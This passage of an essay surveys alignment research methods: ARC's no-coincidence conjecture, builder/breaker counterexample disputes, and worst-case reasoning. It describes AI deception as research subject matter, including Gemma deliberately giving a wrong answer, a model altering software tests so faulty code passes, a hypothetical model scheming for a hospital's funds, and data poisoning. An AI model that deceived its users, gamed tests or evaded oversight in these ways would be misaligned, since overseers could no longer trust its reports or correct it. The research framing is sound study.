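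The 99% figure matters for a similar reason. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which implies that short proofs exist for a huge class of statements of the form "no input does this". ARC, like most experts, believes that NP = coNP is false. With 99%, V can accept a circuit because it looks unusual in a relevant way, without establishing whether P holds.

#### Where the conjecture stands

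The conjecture appears to be open. ARC acknowledges in comments that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. In its favour, Neyman, also of ARC, reports that the small circuits with property P that ARC examined had very obvious structure, though this is weak evidence about large circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post by an outside commenter, argues that under a plausible extra assumption a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. If that argument is right and the assumption holds, the weak form would be harder to prove than it looks, and refuting one of those stronger forms would also refute the weak one.

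A commenter suggested that no example could ever refute the conjecture, because it would have to be a family of circuits that have property P but no short explanation, and a proof that they all have P could itself serve as the explanation. Neyman replied that someone might still refute the conjecture by showing that every possible V misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, but it still thinks researchers could find a particular V that probably works.

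The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since built much of its research around another formal idea, the matching sampling principle. Hilton presents it in *Low probability estimation* as a formal definition for the study of how networks work internally. ARC still treats the no-coincidence conjecture as a test of its outlook, and says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

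That would follow only if the conjecture were false for the right reason, and ARC admits that it could be false merely because of a mistake in the statement. ARC thinks it more likely that the conjecture is true for some unsatisfying reason. The wording doesn't require the advice to describe a circuit's structure, so somebody could prove that a particular V meets every condition even though the advice strings it accepts explain nothing. ARC would then know that its conjecture was true, but not whether neural networks have explanations.

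## When people disagree about what counts as a counterexample

Researchers still tell most failure stories about AI in words, so someone has to judge whether a story is good enough to rule out a proposal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, ran into this problem while drafting a newsletter summary of Christiano's 2021 post about his research method. Christiano had written that he rules out an algorithm if he can tell a plausible story about how it leads to disaster. Shah thought he could tell such a story about any algorithm.

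### A failure story for every scheme

Shah's basic worry was that developers can't fully control which patterns of thought a model learns, or how those patterns will work in new circumstances. Christiano replied that this was not yet a story, because a story has to end with something bad happening. Shah then supplied one:

1. You use an algorithm A to train a model M for some task.
2. While designing A, you fail to consider some circumstance C.
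3. M learns a heuristic H, or rule of thumb, that works in all the circumstances you did consider but fails in C.
4. C happens in the real world and leads to an actual failure.

Shah admitted that he usually couldn't say what H and C would be, and he didn't claim that the story was probable. But it seemed to pass Christiano's test, which was whether the remaining details could be filled in to fit everything Christiano knew about the world. Only a proof that the developers' safeguards would work in every possible circumstance could rule the story out, and Shah thought such a proof was close to impossible.

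Christiano answered that this is "basically where I start". He would even begin with "your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened", since the rest of the work is finding out whether that is plausible. He usually asks first what kind of model the training produced. The model has to do well on the training data and still be capable of killing people in a new situation. He then tries to discredit the story by showing that some other model would do better in training or be easier for training to find. If he can't, he adds more detail and tries again.

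In ARC's story about the human simulator, A is training on easy questions, H is answering as a person who saw the video would, and C is a photograph taped over the lens. The builder can respond to these details, for example by finding training questions on which H and honest reporting give different answers. If the letters are left blank, the story applies to a good scheme as easily as to a bad one. A breaker who could use the blank version would win every round, and the players would never find out which schemes were better.

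Another commenter told a slightly narrower story, about any scheme that trains helper models along the way. In it, the developers at some point train a dangerously misaligned helper before they have another helper that could reduce the risk. This identifies the stage at which things go wrong, but a builder could still ask what the helper had learned and why.

Requests for detail need a limit too. A model may have billions of parameters, and a builder who could demand the value of each one would never lose. Christiano lets himself ask for more detail about a story in any direction, but only a limited number of times before admitting that it seems plausible enough. When another reader asked how compelling a story has to be, Christiano said that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, "so I have a pretty low bar".

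Christiano gave no number, and agreed with Shah that the choice involves discretion. Shah did not think they really disagreed. He did not feel able to use the method himself because he could not reproduce Christiano's intuitions, but he added that this reflected his own abilities more than the method. A reader who later reviewed the post counted its openness on this point as a strength. The reviewer wrote that with impressive technical work, it is often unclear whether you have missed a technical idea or are looking at the author's judgement call. In this post, it is clear that whether a failure story is plausible, an algorithm precise enough or an approach doomed enough is a judgement call.

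This means that two careful people could play the same round and name different winners. One commenter summarised the aim of the method as a logical formula:

there is a proposal p such that, for every plausible world w, p is safe in w

Shah and Christiano were discussing how to tell whether a world is plausible. People can also disagree about whether what happens in that world is safe, or about what p was supposed to mean.

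### Builders who redefine their terms

A builder can avoid losing by changing the meaning of a word whenever a counterexample appears. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called this monster-barring and illustrated it with Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame made of four lengths of wood, each with four sides, joined end to end, gives 0. Each joint has 4 corners and 4 edges, and each length of wood adds 4 long edges and 4 faces, so the total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

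Someone who wants to save the formula can call the frame a monster and deny that it is a polyhedron. If they define a polyhedron as a flat-faced solid that obeys Euler's formula, no counterexample is possible, and the formula no longer gives any information about solids. They might instead exclude solids with a hole running through them. A critic can test this version on a cube with a smaller cubical cavity sealed inside it. No hole runs through the solid, but it has two full sets of corners, edges and faces, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Excluding holes was still the better repair, because anyone could tell which solids the formula covered before counting.

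The same check works for definitions of alignment. Suppose a builder defines alignment by users' approval, and a breaker offers the counterexample of an assistant that flatters its users. The builder replies that those users don't *really* approve. If real approval means the approval users would give after reading a full record of the assistant's mistakes, the breaker can look for users who read the record and still prefer to be flattered. But if it means approval that only good assistants receive, the definition is circular, because applying it requires already knowing which assistants are good. The breaker can find out which meaning the builder is using by asking the builder to apply the new wording to another case before anyone has said whether that case is a failure.

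Breakers can stretch words as well. Suppose a SmartVault keeps its diamond safe and reports everything honestly, and its owner becomes so relaxed about security that they leave the front door open and lose a painting. A breaker could call this a failure of the vault's AI, but only by using "failure" so broadly that a good lock would also fail if it made its owner careless.

Narrowing a claim is often reasonable. Before the first round, ARC limited ELK to questions with clear answers, so a builder can fairly rely on that limit. A builder who narrows a claim after a counterexample defeats it should concede that the original claim was false and list the dangers the new one no longer covers.

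### One case with two verdicts

Sometimes two people disagree about a counterexample because each is consistently using a different definition of alignment. In 2018, Christiano proposed calling a system aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, a property now known as intent alignment. Under an outcome-based definition, a system is aligned if the results of its actions are acceptable to the people affected.

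Suppose a system that measures drugs for a hospital is trying to do what the staff want, but it confuses micrograms with milligrams and gives patients a thousand times the right dose. The system is aligned but mistaken under the intent-based definition, and misaligned under the outcome-based one. Now suppose a different system wants to take over the hospital's bank account, but the staff watch it so closely that it does its job perfectly for ten years. This system is aligned under the outcome-based definition but not under the intent-based one.

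Supporters of each definition can therefore offer one of these systems as a counterexample to the other definition. More facts won't settle the disagreement, because both sides already know everything about the two systems. They disagree because they want to use the word "aligned" for different purposes. The hospital's managers mainly want to know whether patients will survive, but a researcher may want to distinguish systems that work against people from systems that make mistakes, because the two need different treatment. Better testing might catch the confusion over units, and a well-meaning system would cooperate with the testers, while a system working against people would have a reason to mislead them.

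A breaker can avoid this disagreement by attacking a claim that relies on the definition. The overdose refutes the claim that an intent-aligned system is safe to put in charge of the drugs, though it does not show that intent alignment is a bad concept. Supporters of either definition should accept this.

Christiano's 2021 post focuses on a failure that seems harder to argue about. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. An honest mistake about units would clearly not count. But applying the definition requires people to recognise strategic deception, which researchers have found difficult even when they could read the whole conversation.

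### Disputed cases of deception

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for examples of AI behaviour that they could confidently label as honest or deceptive, because such examples are needed to evaluate a deception detector. They concluded that researchers do not yet have the examples they need.

Part of the trouble is that deception comes in several levels, which Smith and colleagues adapt from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play, perhaps because it has learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because they expect the bluff to make an opponent believe something false. Smith and colleagues want a detector for behaviour like the poker player's. To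 test the dog, they suggest watching whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting from habit.

Language models raise a further problem because they readily play characters. In one test from the MASK benchmark, the model is given the role of a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that only the agent knows about, and the President comes to ask whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with something like a scene from a thriller, in which the agent gives his word that the documents are safe. MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and point out that an actor who says false things on stage is not trying to fool the audience.

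They looked for evidence by asking several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. All the models except Gemma, the smallest, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered "AI safety researcher" or "AI engineer" for the MASK prompts, and rarely for the real ones. This evidence is only suggestive, since the questions themselves might have prompted the doubts about the scenarios.

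Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model, hoping to create a simple situation in which it would lie about its identity. They then found it very hard to convince Gemini that it wasn't Qwen. But after a MASK prompt, the model almost always gave its real identity when they told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked about itself. Gemini was also easier to correct when they had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They think that telling Gemini it was Qwen, without mentioning pretending, probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case its false answer was sincere.

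Another test comes from an early version of a dataset that its creators have since revised. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help them build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Knowingly giving a wrong answer seems like lying to prevent harm, but someone who wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was combining its usual refusal with the instruction to answer in one letter, though they allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

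In all these cases, people can agree on every word of the transcript and still disagree about the label. Researchers who study animals can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or escape, and then work out what it believes from what it does. Researchers who study a language model are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in a pure conversation its only actions are the statements whose honesty is in question.

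In a round of the game, a breaker might report that a model trained under the builder's scheme deceived its users, and the builder might answer that the model was only playing a part. That answer might be monster-barring, or it might be true. The players can make some progress by asking what else should happen if the builder is right. A model playing a part should usually drop it when told to stop, so the builder can predict this before anyone tries it. Some doubt would remain even if the prediction came true, since a deceptive model might also confess when challenged.

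### Definitions fitted to a few cases

Even when people agree on their verdicts, those verdicts may cover too few cases to tell which definition is right. Philosophers and computer scientists who try to define "cause" have had this problem for decades. A natural definition, which lawyers also use, is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tests it on a well-known story. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was also perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, the definition implies that her throw didn't cause it to break, yet nearly everyone wants to say that it did.

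Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that lets you ask the but-for question in an altered situation. If Billy had not thrown, Suzy's throw would have made all the difference, so it was a cause. Unfortunately, the same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause, since it would have made all the difference if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl dealt with this by adding facts about whose rock hits the bottle and by restricting the alterations people can make. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the story becomes:

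- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = 1 if Billy throws and Suzy does not hit, otherwise 0
- Bottle shatters = 1 if Suzy hits or Billy hits, otherwise 0

In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case where the definition gave an arguably wrong answer, which led to a revised version in 2005. Other people then found counterexamples to the revision. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) added a theory of what normally happens, because equations like these were not enough to match most people's intuitions. He also showed that the 2005 version lacked a mathematical property it had been claimed to have, and that other researchers' results relied on.

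The 2015 version is simpler. You may change whether the suspected cause happened, and you may hold other facts fixed, but only as they actually were. If Suzy does not throw, and you hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever other facts you hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause.

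The answer about Suzy depends on how the case is described as well as on the definition. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy have identical roles, and no definition based only on the model could tell them apart. People who agree on a definition and on the verdict about Suzy could still disagree about which facts belong in the model.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that one is useful. His new version has real advantages. He proves that it agrees with the other two versions about ordinary but-for causes and that it is the strictest of the three. It also handles the standard examples with fewer conditions.

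The standard examples in the literature, however, are such a small sample that two definitions could agree on all of them and disagree on most other cases. If an effect depends on two yes-or-no events, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for when it happens, and "the bottle breaks if either person throws" is one of them. With four events there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and with five there are more than four billion. Many of these are trivial or differ only in the names of the events, but nobody has intuitions about more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

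There are even fewer cases for testing definitions of alignment. If a definition classifies the flatterer and the stolen diamond correctly, that may be because its author had both in mind while writing it. A better test would use cases the author had not seen.

### When a theory should overrule a verdict

So far the verdict on a case has always taken priority over the definition. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that this is sometimes a mistake. He notes that philosophers of knowledge and causation usually drop a theory as soon as it conflicts with an intuition about a case, while philosophers working in ethics are more patient. For example, utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best overall results, which seems to imply that punishing an innocent person is occasionally right. Most philosophers count this against utilitarianism, but few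 think it immediately refutes the theory. Unless some difference between the fields justifies treating intuitions differently, somebody is making a mistake, and Weatherson thinks it is usually the philosophers of knowledge and causation.

Weatherson's main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The SmartVault can be used to construct a case against it, which philosophers would call a Gettier case. An owner looks at a monitor that has always been reliable, sees the diamond, and believes it is in the vault. The picture froze yesterday, but the diamond happens to be there. The belief is true and the owner has good reasons for it, yet it seems wrong to say that the owner knows the diamond is there. Weatherson agrees that it seems wrong, but asks how much this should count against the theory.

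Intuitions are sometimes wrong in other areas. People make systematic errors about probability, and for thousands of years many thought slavery acceptable. People also used to class whales as fish. They could have corrected this without learning anything new about whales, by noticing that most fish had something more important in common than living in water. It is also hard to check how reliable intuitions are. People could test Galileo's telescope by looking at distant mountains and then walking to them, but there is no obvious equivalent for a judgement about knowledge. Mizrahi points out that a counterexample proves only that either the theory is false or some other assumption is, such as the assumption that our judgements about imaginary cases are a good guide to the truth.

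Weatherson therefore proposes to judge a theory in four ways:

1. It should conflict with few intuitions, especially strong ones. A conflict does less damage if the theory's defenders can explain why the mistaken intuition arises.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences. For example, a definition of a good decision should not change its answer when somebody redescribes the same options.
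3. The concept should be important to theory, and so should the terms that define it.
4. It should be simple.

A theory can reform our judgements in this way but can't overturn most of them. "Someone knows a fact if they exist and the fact is true" is simple, but it conflicts with almost everything people say about knowledge. Weatherson thinks the theory that knowledge is justified true belief might do well enough on the last three tests to make up for its failures on the first, though he does not call this likely.

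His argument can apply to AI. Suppose a definition counts a flood-forecasting system as honest if it always reports the probability it has calculated. The system reports a 10% chance of a flood, and the flood comes. Many residents would feel misled by the system. But if its calculations are good, a flood should follow about one in ten such forecasts, so the definition should stand. A defender of the definition can also explain the residents' reaction, since people whose homes have just flooded naturally judge a forecast by what happened.

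The objection is that most definitions of alignment do not warrant this kind of trust. Weatherson is defending a theory that is simple, systematic and already largely successful. No definition of alignment has a comparable record, so when one conflicts with a strong verdict, the definition is usually less reliable than the verdict. Errors also have different consequences. Philosophers who wrongly decide that the owner of the frozen monitor knows where the diamond is have misdescribed the word "know", but developers who wrongly decide that the flatterer is aligned may release it. Simplicity is also riskier when a definition is used in training, since a simple measure may leave out the feature that separates a good system from one that merely scores well.

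There is also no agreed way to weigh the four considerations against one another, so a builder could always claim that their definition is simple enough to outweigh the latest counterexample. One way to prevent this is to require the builder to explain why people misjudge the case, and to give independent reasons for accepting that explanation. Weatherson gives the example of Gilbert Ryle, who thought that an ordinary act such as scratching your head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice replied that the act is voluntary, and that calling it so only sounds odd because people rarely mention that an act was voluntary unless something about it was suspect. Grice's general account of conversation already supported this explanation. Probability theory offers similar support to someone defending the flood forecaster, but someone defending the flatterer has no such independent support.

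### Ways of settling the dispute

Players can prevent some of these disputes by stating what a definition is for. *examples and counterexamples*, a 2004 blog post, illustrates this with David Hume, who held that every simple idea copies something a person has experienced. Hume himself imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and accepted that he could picture the missing shade. The post argues that this would matter if Hume wanted to prove that exceptions are absolutely impossible, but he wanted a good generalisation about how the mind naturally works. The case is artificial, it relies on his principle for all the other shades, and it suggests only a handful of similar exceptions.

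Stating the purpose can also help players decide which cases to admit. ARC accepts only test cases that are logically consistent and physically possible, but *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that philosophers have no theoretical reason to insist on possibility. An impossible case might still reveal something about how people use a word, which is useful if the aim is to analyse the word's meaning. Players can leave such a case out when the aim is to train a safe system, because it can't happen and so can't hurt anyone.

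Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could specify which deceptive behaviours a detector should find in present-day models, such as changing a software test so that faulty code passes. A detector that found these might still miss strategic deception, but people could at least agree on whether it worked. This seems to be the best place to start, because it takes little work and removes disputes like the one over the hospital. Builders might choose a purpose their scheme already serves, so they should also state what that purpose leaves out.

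Players can also agree on verdicts before they see the proposal. The commenter who wrote Christiano's aim as a formula compared his method with techniques for writing programs automatically. One part of the software proposes a program, and another searches for an input on which it fails. That input is added to a list, and the next program has to work on every input in the list. A shared list of AI cases would make monster-barring harder, because everyone would already have agreed on how to classify the cases. It would also exclude Shah's all-purpose story, which doesn't describe a specific situation to judge.

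Such a list would have the same weakness as the causation debate, since builders could fit their definitions to it. Keeping some cases secret until the builder has finished would help. The list would also need updating. Smith and colleagues warn that a test of deception designed for one model may not work for another, because the new model may respond quite differently to the same prompt.

An outside judge could rule on cases that nobody foresaw. Someone with no stake in the proposal has less reason to stop asking questions at a convenient moment. But the choice of judge may decide the result. Weatherson mentions experiments by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich in which not everyone shared the usual intuition about Gettier cases. AI judges would not solve this, since they can also interpret the same specification differently. Asking several judges separately would be more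 informative. If nearly all of them call a case a failure, the builder should probably accept it. If they split evenly, the case is a poor counterexample, and the split may mean that the definition needs clearer wording.

Formalisation does the most to resolve disagreement, because it lets people settle a verdict by proof, but they can still find a gap like the one that cost the bank its money. In the comments on his post, Christiano guessed that for almost any practical system with a security proof, someone with theoretical training could quickly describe attacks that the proof does not rule out. This did not alarm him, because he thought that experts had usually described such attacks already and that, in practice, people gave them low priority.

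These remedies leave open how much detail a failure story needs. Players could agree before the round begins on how many details the builder may request. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would prevent the breaker from winning with a story that has no specifics, or the builder from winning by asking about the billionth parameter.

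## Whether an unlikely case should count

A breaker can supply every detail the builder asks for and still have described something that will almost certainly never happen. Whether such a case defeats the proposal depends on which cases the players have agreed to admit. Demski gives a simple example in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The builder's plan works as long as at least one of several coin tosses comes up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all come up tails. Three possible rules treat this objection differently:

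| Rule | A case counts if | "All tails" counts | A proposal with no such case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | it contradicts nothing the players know | however many coins there are | works in every situation their knowledge allows |
| Plausibility | the players find it believable | for ten coins, but not for a billion | has no failure they find believable |
| Threshold | its probability is above a stated number, here one in a million | for up to 19 coins | has no single failure more probable than that |

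Under the consistency rule, the players don't have to argue about probabilities, but they must reject the plan with a billion coins, which nobody would hesitate to rely on. ARC uses this rule, with some shared assumptions about how training works. Christiano describes his own test as plausibility, but he counts so many stories as plausible that the two rules are nearly the same. He will keep considering a story, however strange, until it contradicts some clear assumption about reality that a scheme might need. He then wants to state the assumption precisely, so that he can say of a scheme that survives, "this works if these assumptions hold".

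A threshold looks more practical, but it can exclude many small risks that add up. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes a terrorist who joins the team labeling the training data for a powerful AI and poisons the data. Shlegeris doesn't think this is very likely, but thinks there are probably a hundred other stories about as plausible. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10%. A builder who considers only cases with a probability above 1% could dismiss each of them separately, so the threshold has to apply to their combined probability. Demski allows for this by letting the breaker count similar cases together when one improbable counterexample makes it obvious that there are many more.

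A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* suggests a standard between the worst case and the average. Engineers already use this kind of standard for websites when they measure, for example, the delay that 99% of requests stay under. This works because it matters little if the other 1% are very slow. It would be a poor standard for a system that could cause a catastrophe, since all the harm might be in the 1% left out.

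### Why ARC plays for the worst case

ARC's argument for the stricter standard has four premises:

1. Methods that work on present systems may break down quickly as systems improve.
2. Clear warnings may come too late.
3. Simple, extreme cases let researchers test ideas quickly.
4. A harder target narrows the search.

The first premise starts from the fact that most ways of keeping a model honest depend on details of what neural networks learn and how they generalise, which could change as developers build larger networks. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that it would take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He noted that the cost of getting the same performance from an AI system halves in roughly a year. This makes little difference while AI does a small part of the world's work, but once AI systems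 can replace researchers, halving their cost is like doubling the number of researchers. A method that people had refined for years on weaker systems might then have to control much stronger ones before anyone could develop a replacement.

On the second premise, Christiano told Filan that people might be unsure whether things were going well or badly. By the time they found out, AI systems could be doing most of the important work. People who wanted to take that work back would have nobody else to give it to, and the systems might be able to stop them. The GPT-4o update is a partial counterexample to this premise, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and restored the old version. But people would get no such warning from the human simulator, which answers correctly until someone tampers with the vault in a way that people can't see.

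Both premises are forecasts. If they are right, a method that works however models turn out would be very valuable, but they don't show that such a method exists or that researchers could find it through theoretical work.

The other two premises are about how to search. Christiano thinks it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to work out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can reject ideas much faster than an experimenter could test them. Worst cases can also be easier to reason about. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that average-case theorems tend to be painful to prove and often come long after worst-case ones.

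#### Why the builder can't call the Bayes net unrealistic

A reader of ARC's report was uneasy about how much it relied on the assumption that people reason with a Bayes net, which seemed a doubtful model of how people think. The reply separated two questions the reader might have had.

The builder can't simply dismiss a case as unrealistic, because the builder has promised a scheme that works in the worst case, even if that case is unrealistic. The builder may concentrate on Bayes nets, even though a real person or predictor might think in some other way, because the breaker chose this test case. If the builder finds a scheme that handles it, the breaker can return with a more complicated case.

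The Bayes net is therefore a first test, and neither player has to believe in it. The reader had thought it was a fixed part of the method. They accepted this explanation but remained wary of the human Bayes net, and planned to reread the report to look for points they disagreed with.

This defence assumes that a scheme which fails on simple minds would also fail on complicated ones. Christiano thinks so because he has seen no scheme that relies on a model being complicated. A large, messy model is more likely to have some part with any given good property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can understand. But it is less likely to have that property in every part, and a deceptive model needs only one part without it. If somebody found a scheme that relied on complexity, ARC's order of play would be a mistake, because the breaker would reject the scheme in the first round.

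#### Whether the target is too hard

The fourth premise is that a harder target makes it easier to choose between ideas. Many schemes might work if models turn out to be convenient, and it is hard to tell on paper which would. Few seem to work in the worst case, and the builder can learn from how each one fails what the next scheme must handle.

However, a target can be so hard that nothing meets it. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* who wrote a PhD thesis on worst-case assumptions expects most such assumptions to make the problem "entirely impossible". In machine learning, for example, no method can guarantee good predictions if nothing is assumed about how future data relates to past data. The commenter is more optimistic than Shlegeris that assumptions based on experiments will still hold for much more capable systems.

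Another commenter replied that this depends on what you ask for. If an opponent chooses each day's weather to make your forecasts wrong, you can't predict it. But whatever the opponent does, some methods will do almost as well, over many days, as the best of ten forecasters you could have followed. Researchers call the shortfall regret. The commenter hoped that "having your robot not deliberately murder you" would be a similarly reasonable goal, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether it was feasible.

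ELK has a similar form. ARC asks only that the model not give an answer it knows is worse than another, so the standard is easier to meet when the model knows less. This removes the most obvious reason to think the standard can't be met, but gives no reason to think it can be.

Christiano wants theoretical and practical work to go on at the same time, because he does not expect arguments on paper to be enough. He thinks that if somebody found a good algorithm, making it work would eventually take far more effort than finding it. Some questions are also purely practical. A theorist might show that the safe version of a system costs only a limited amount more to train, but developers would want to know whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much.

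### Adversaries and accidents

Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* because people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them, as he had recently noticed himself doing. He mainly distinguishes a process that is searching for a way to defeat you from one that might defeat you by accident.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI has a billion possible plans and only one replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, but this plan has the best predicted video. A thorough search will choose it every time, so its rarity doesn't protect the owner. The training that produces the reporter is different, because it doesn't select for reporters that will deceive the owner. If half of the reporters it might produce were direct translators, the owner would have about an even chance of getting one. Shlegeris argues that with rare bad models of this kind, what matters is "how common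 they are, not whether they exist at all".

This weakens what the human simulator shows. The breaker has established that training could produce it, but a developer deciding whether to use a scheme next year needs to know how often it would. ARC counts the case for a different reason, which Shlegeris compares to the reasoning of cryptographers. When cryptographers invented ways for strangers to communicate privately, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, a scheme that produces a direct translator even when the alternatives have the same loss would also work if training happened to favour direct translators.

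Researchers may also study bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic function of alignment progress, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same progress does about 25 times as much good in the first case. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely therefore has a reason to work on scenarios worse than they expect. One commenter added that this changes if everyone else is already working on those scenarios.

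The right reply to "that's far-fetched" depends on which reason the breaker has:

- If something is searching for the bad outcome, the breaker can agree that it would be a strange thing to happen by chance. The builder then has to show that no such outcome exists, or that the search could not find it.
- If the process is more like a random draw, the players should argue about how many of the possible results are bad.
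- If the breaker wants a general solution, they can admit that the case is unlikely and ask the builder to solve it anyway. The builder can object that the assumption makes the problem impossible.
- If the breaker is choosing where to work, the players should discuss where effort would help most.

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris thanks for suggestions, reduces these to two questions: when you should believe that things will go badly, and when you should concentrate on situations where they do. ARC's test cases mostly address the second question, so it is a mistake to read them as predictions.

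### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, told Demski in 2022 that the game leads researchers into strange and complicated plans. His example of a network that learns by imitation and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond shows why this could be a serious drawback. Turner guesses that, when the rewards begin, the network would know about training processes in general but would not have a detailed model of its own training process.

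Each reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the action. If the network approached the diamond because it recognised a diamond, training will strengthen the connection between that concept and its choices. Once the network reliably approaches diamonds, training has little error left to correct, so a rival motive such as "do whatever produces reward" may never develop. The result would depend on the network's early concepts and on the details of training.

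Turner admits that this argument may fail. He complains that researchers respond to the breaker by designing elaborate schemes in which modelling the reward process would be a disadvantage, instead of studying how the network's motives form. For example, they could take a network trained by imitation, inspect its internals to find the concepts behind its first decisions, and watch how training by reward connects those concepts to its behaviour.

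He agrees that if researchers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, they should add up the probabilities as they stand. But when they are choosing an approach to study, and an experiment could greatly reduce their uncertainty, they don't have to treat their current doubts as fixed. A counterexample based on those doubts may lead them to abandon the simplest solution just before they would have learned that it works.

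This objection holds even if the breaker's case is possible, because moving on could still be a bad decision. Suppose ordinary training has a 40% chance of producing a network that cares about diamonds, and a year of experiments would show whether it does. Under the consistency rule, the breaker defeats ordinary training at once, and the builder might spend that year on a scheme with a much smaller chance of working.

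Demski first answers that the game doesn't require the consistency rule. A builder who thinks a counterexample is improbable can make a weaker claim, such as that a plan is very likely to work, and state the assumptions that make the counterexample improbable. The breaker then attacks those assumptions. The chance that ten coins all land tails is about one in a thousand, which might be too high for a plan that has to prevent a catastrophe, but with billions of coins the players can ignore that chance.

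Demski also allows experiments in the game, so if the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can test it. Turner sketched a round in which the builder defended simple training by reward and the breaker asked about the particular training algorithm. He agreed that a game like this would be productive. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and didn't know much about how Demski played.

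#### The other side of the hill

After these concessions, they still disagreed about how much an experiment on a current system can show about a far more capable one. Demski thinks it reasonable to expect that a small network won't model its own training. But a large enough network contains so many smaller networks, formed by chance when its parameters were first set, that one of them may already represent the unwanted motive. Training would then have to separate that motive from the wanted one, even though both fit the data. Demski compares the difficulty to that of telling what the landscape is like over the next hill "by only checking things on this side of the hill".

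Turner replied that training moves a network in whichever direction reduces its loss fastest. He expects this to favour simple features at first, such as detectors for the edges of objects, which would then influence what the network learns later. He allowed that the network might eventually model its training process and even deceive people, "but not right away". He also objected that one could tell Demski's story about any loss function, even a perfect one. This is similar to Shah's complaint about failure stories that fit every scheme. Another commenter accepted this conclusion and suggested that it might be the best explanation of why alignment is hard.

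Demski would regard the danger of hidden motives as mostly solved if researchers had a measure of simplicity that they had good reason to think would exclude networks that model their own training. But the obvious measures don't seem to work. The shortest program that fits a great deal of data about our universe might well contain a model of the universe, including the computers that run the training.

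Later results on language models show that some properties change a great deal with capability. Someone who had tested only the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's 2026 experiments could have concluded that "belief" was not a useful word for any language model. This supports Demski's caution, as does Smith and colleagues' 2025 warning about reusing a deception test on a new model. But researchers discovered the change in belief by comparing models, as Turner wants them to, and a trend across several models is better evidence about the next one than a result from a single model. Even the strongest models in these experiments are on this side of Demski's hill, so none of the experiments can decide the dispute.

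### A guarantee with a number in it

Demski's favourite example of a good safety argument is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It lets the builder make a probabilistic claim without knowing what might go wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. If the AI always takes the most profitable action, and that action causes a crash, the crash is certain.

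A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks the actions by expected performance and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

Suppose there are a million equally likely trades, and the most profitable one causes a crash. An ordinary trader picks it one time in a million and a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best 10,000 trades, so its chance of causing a crash is 1 in 10,000.

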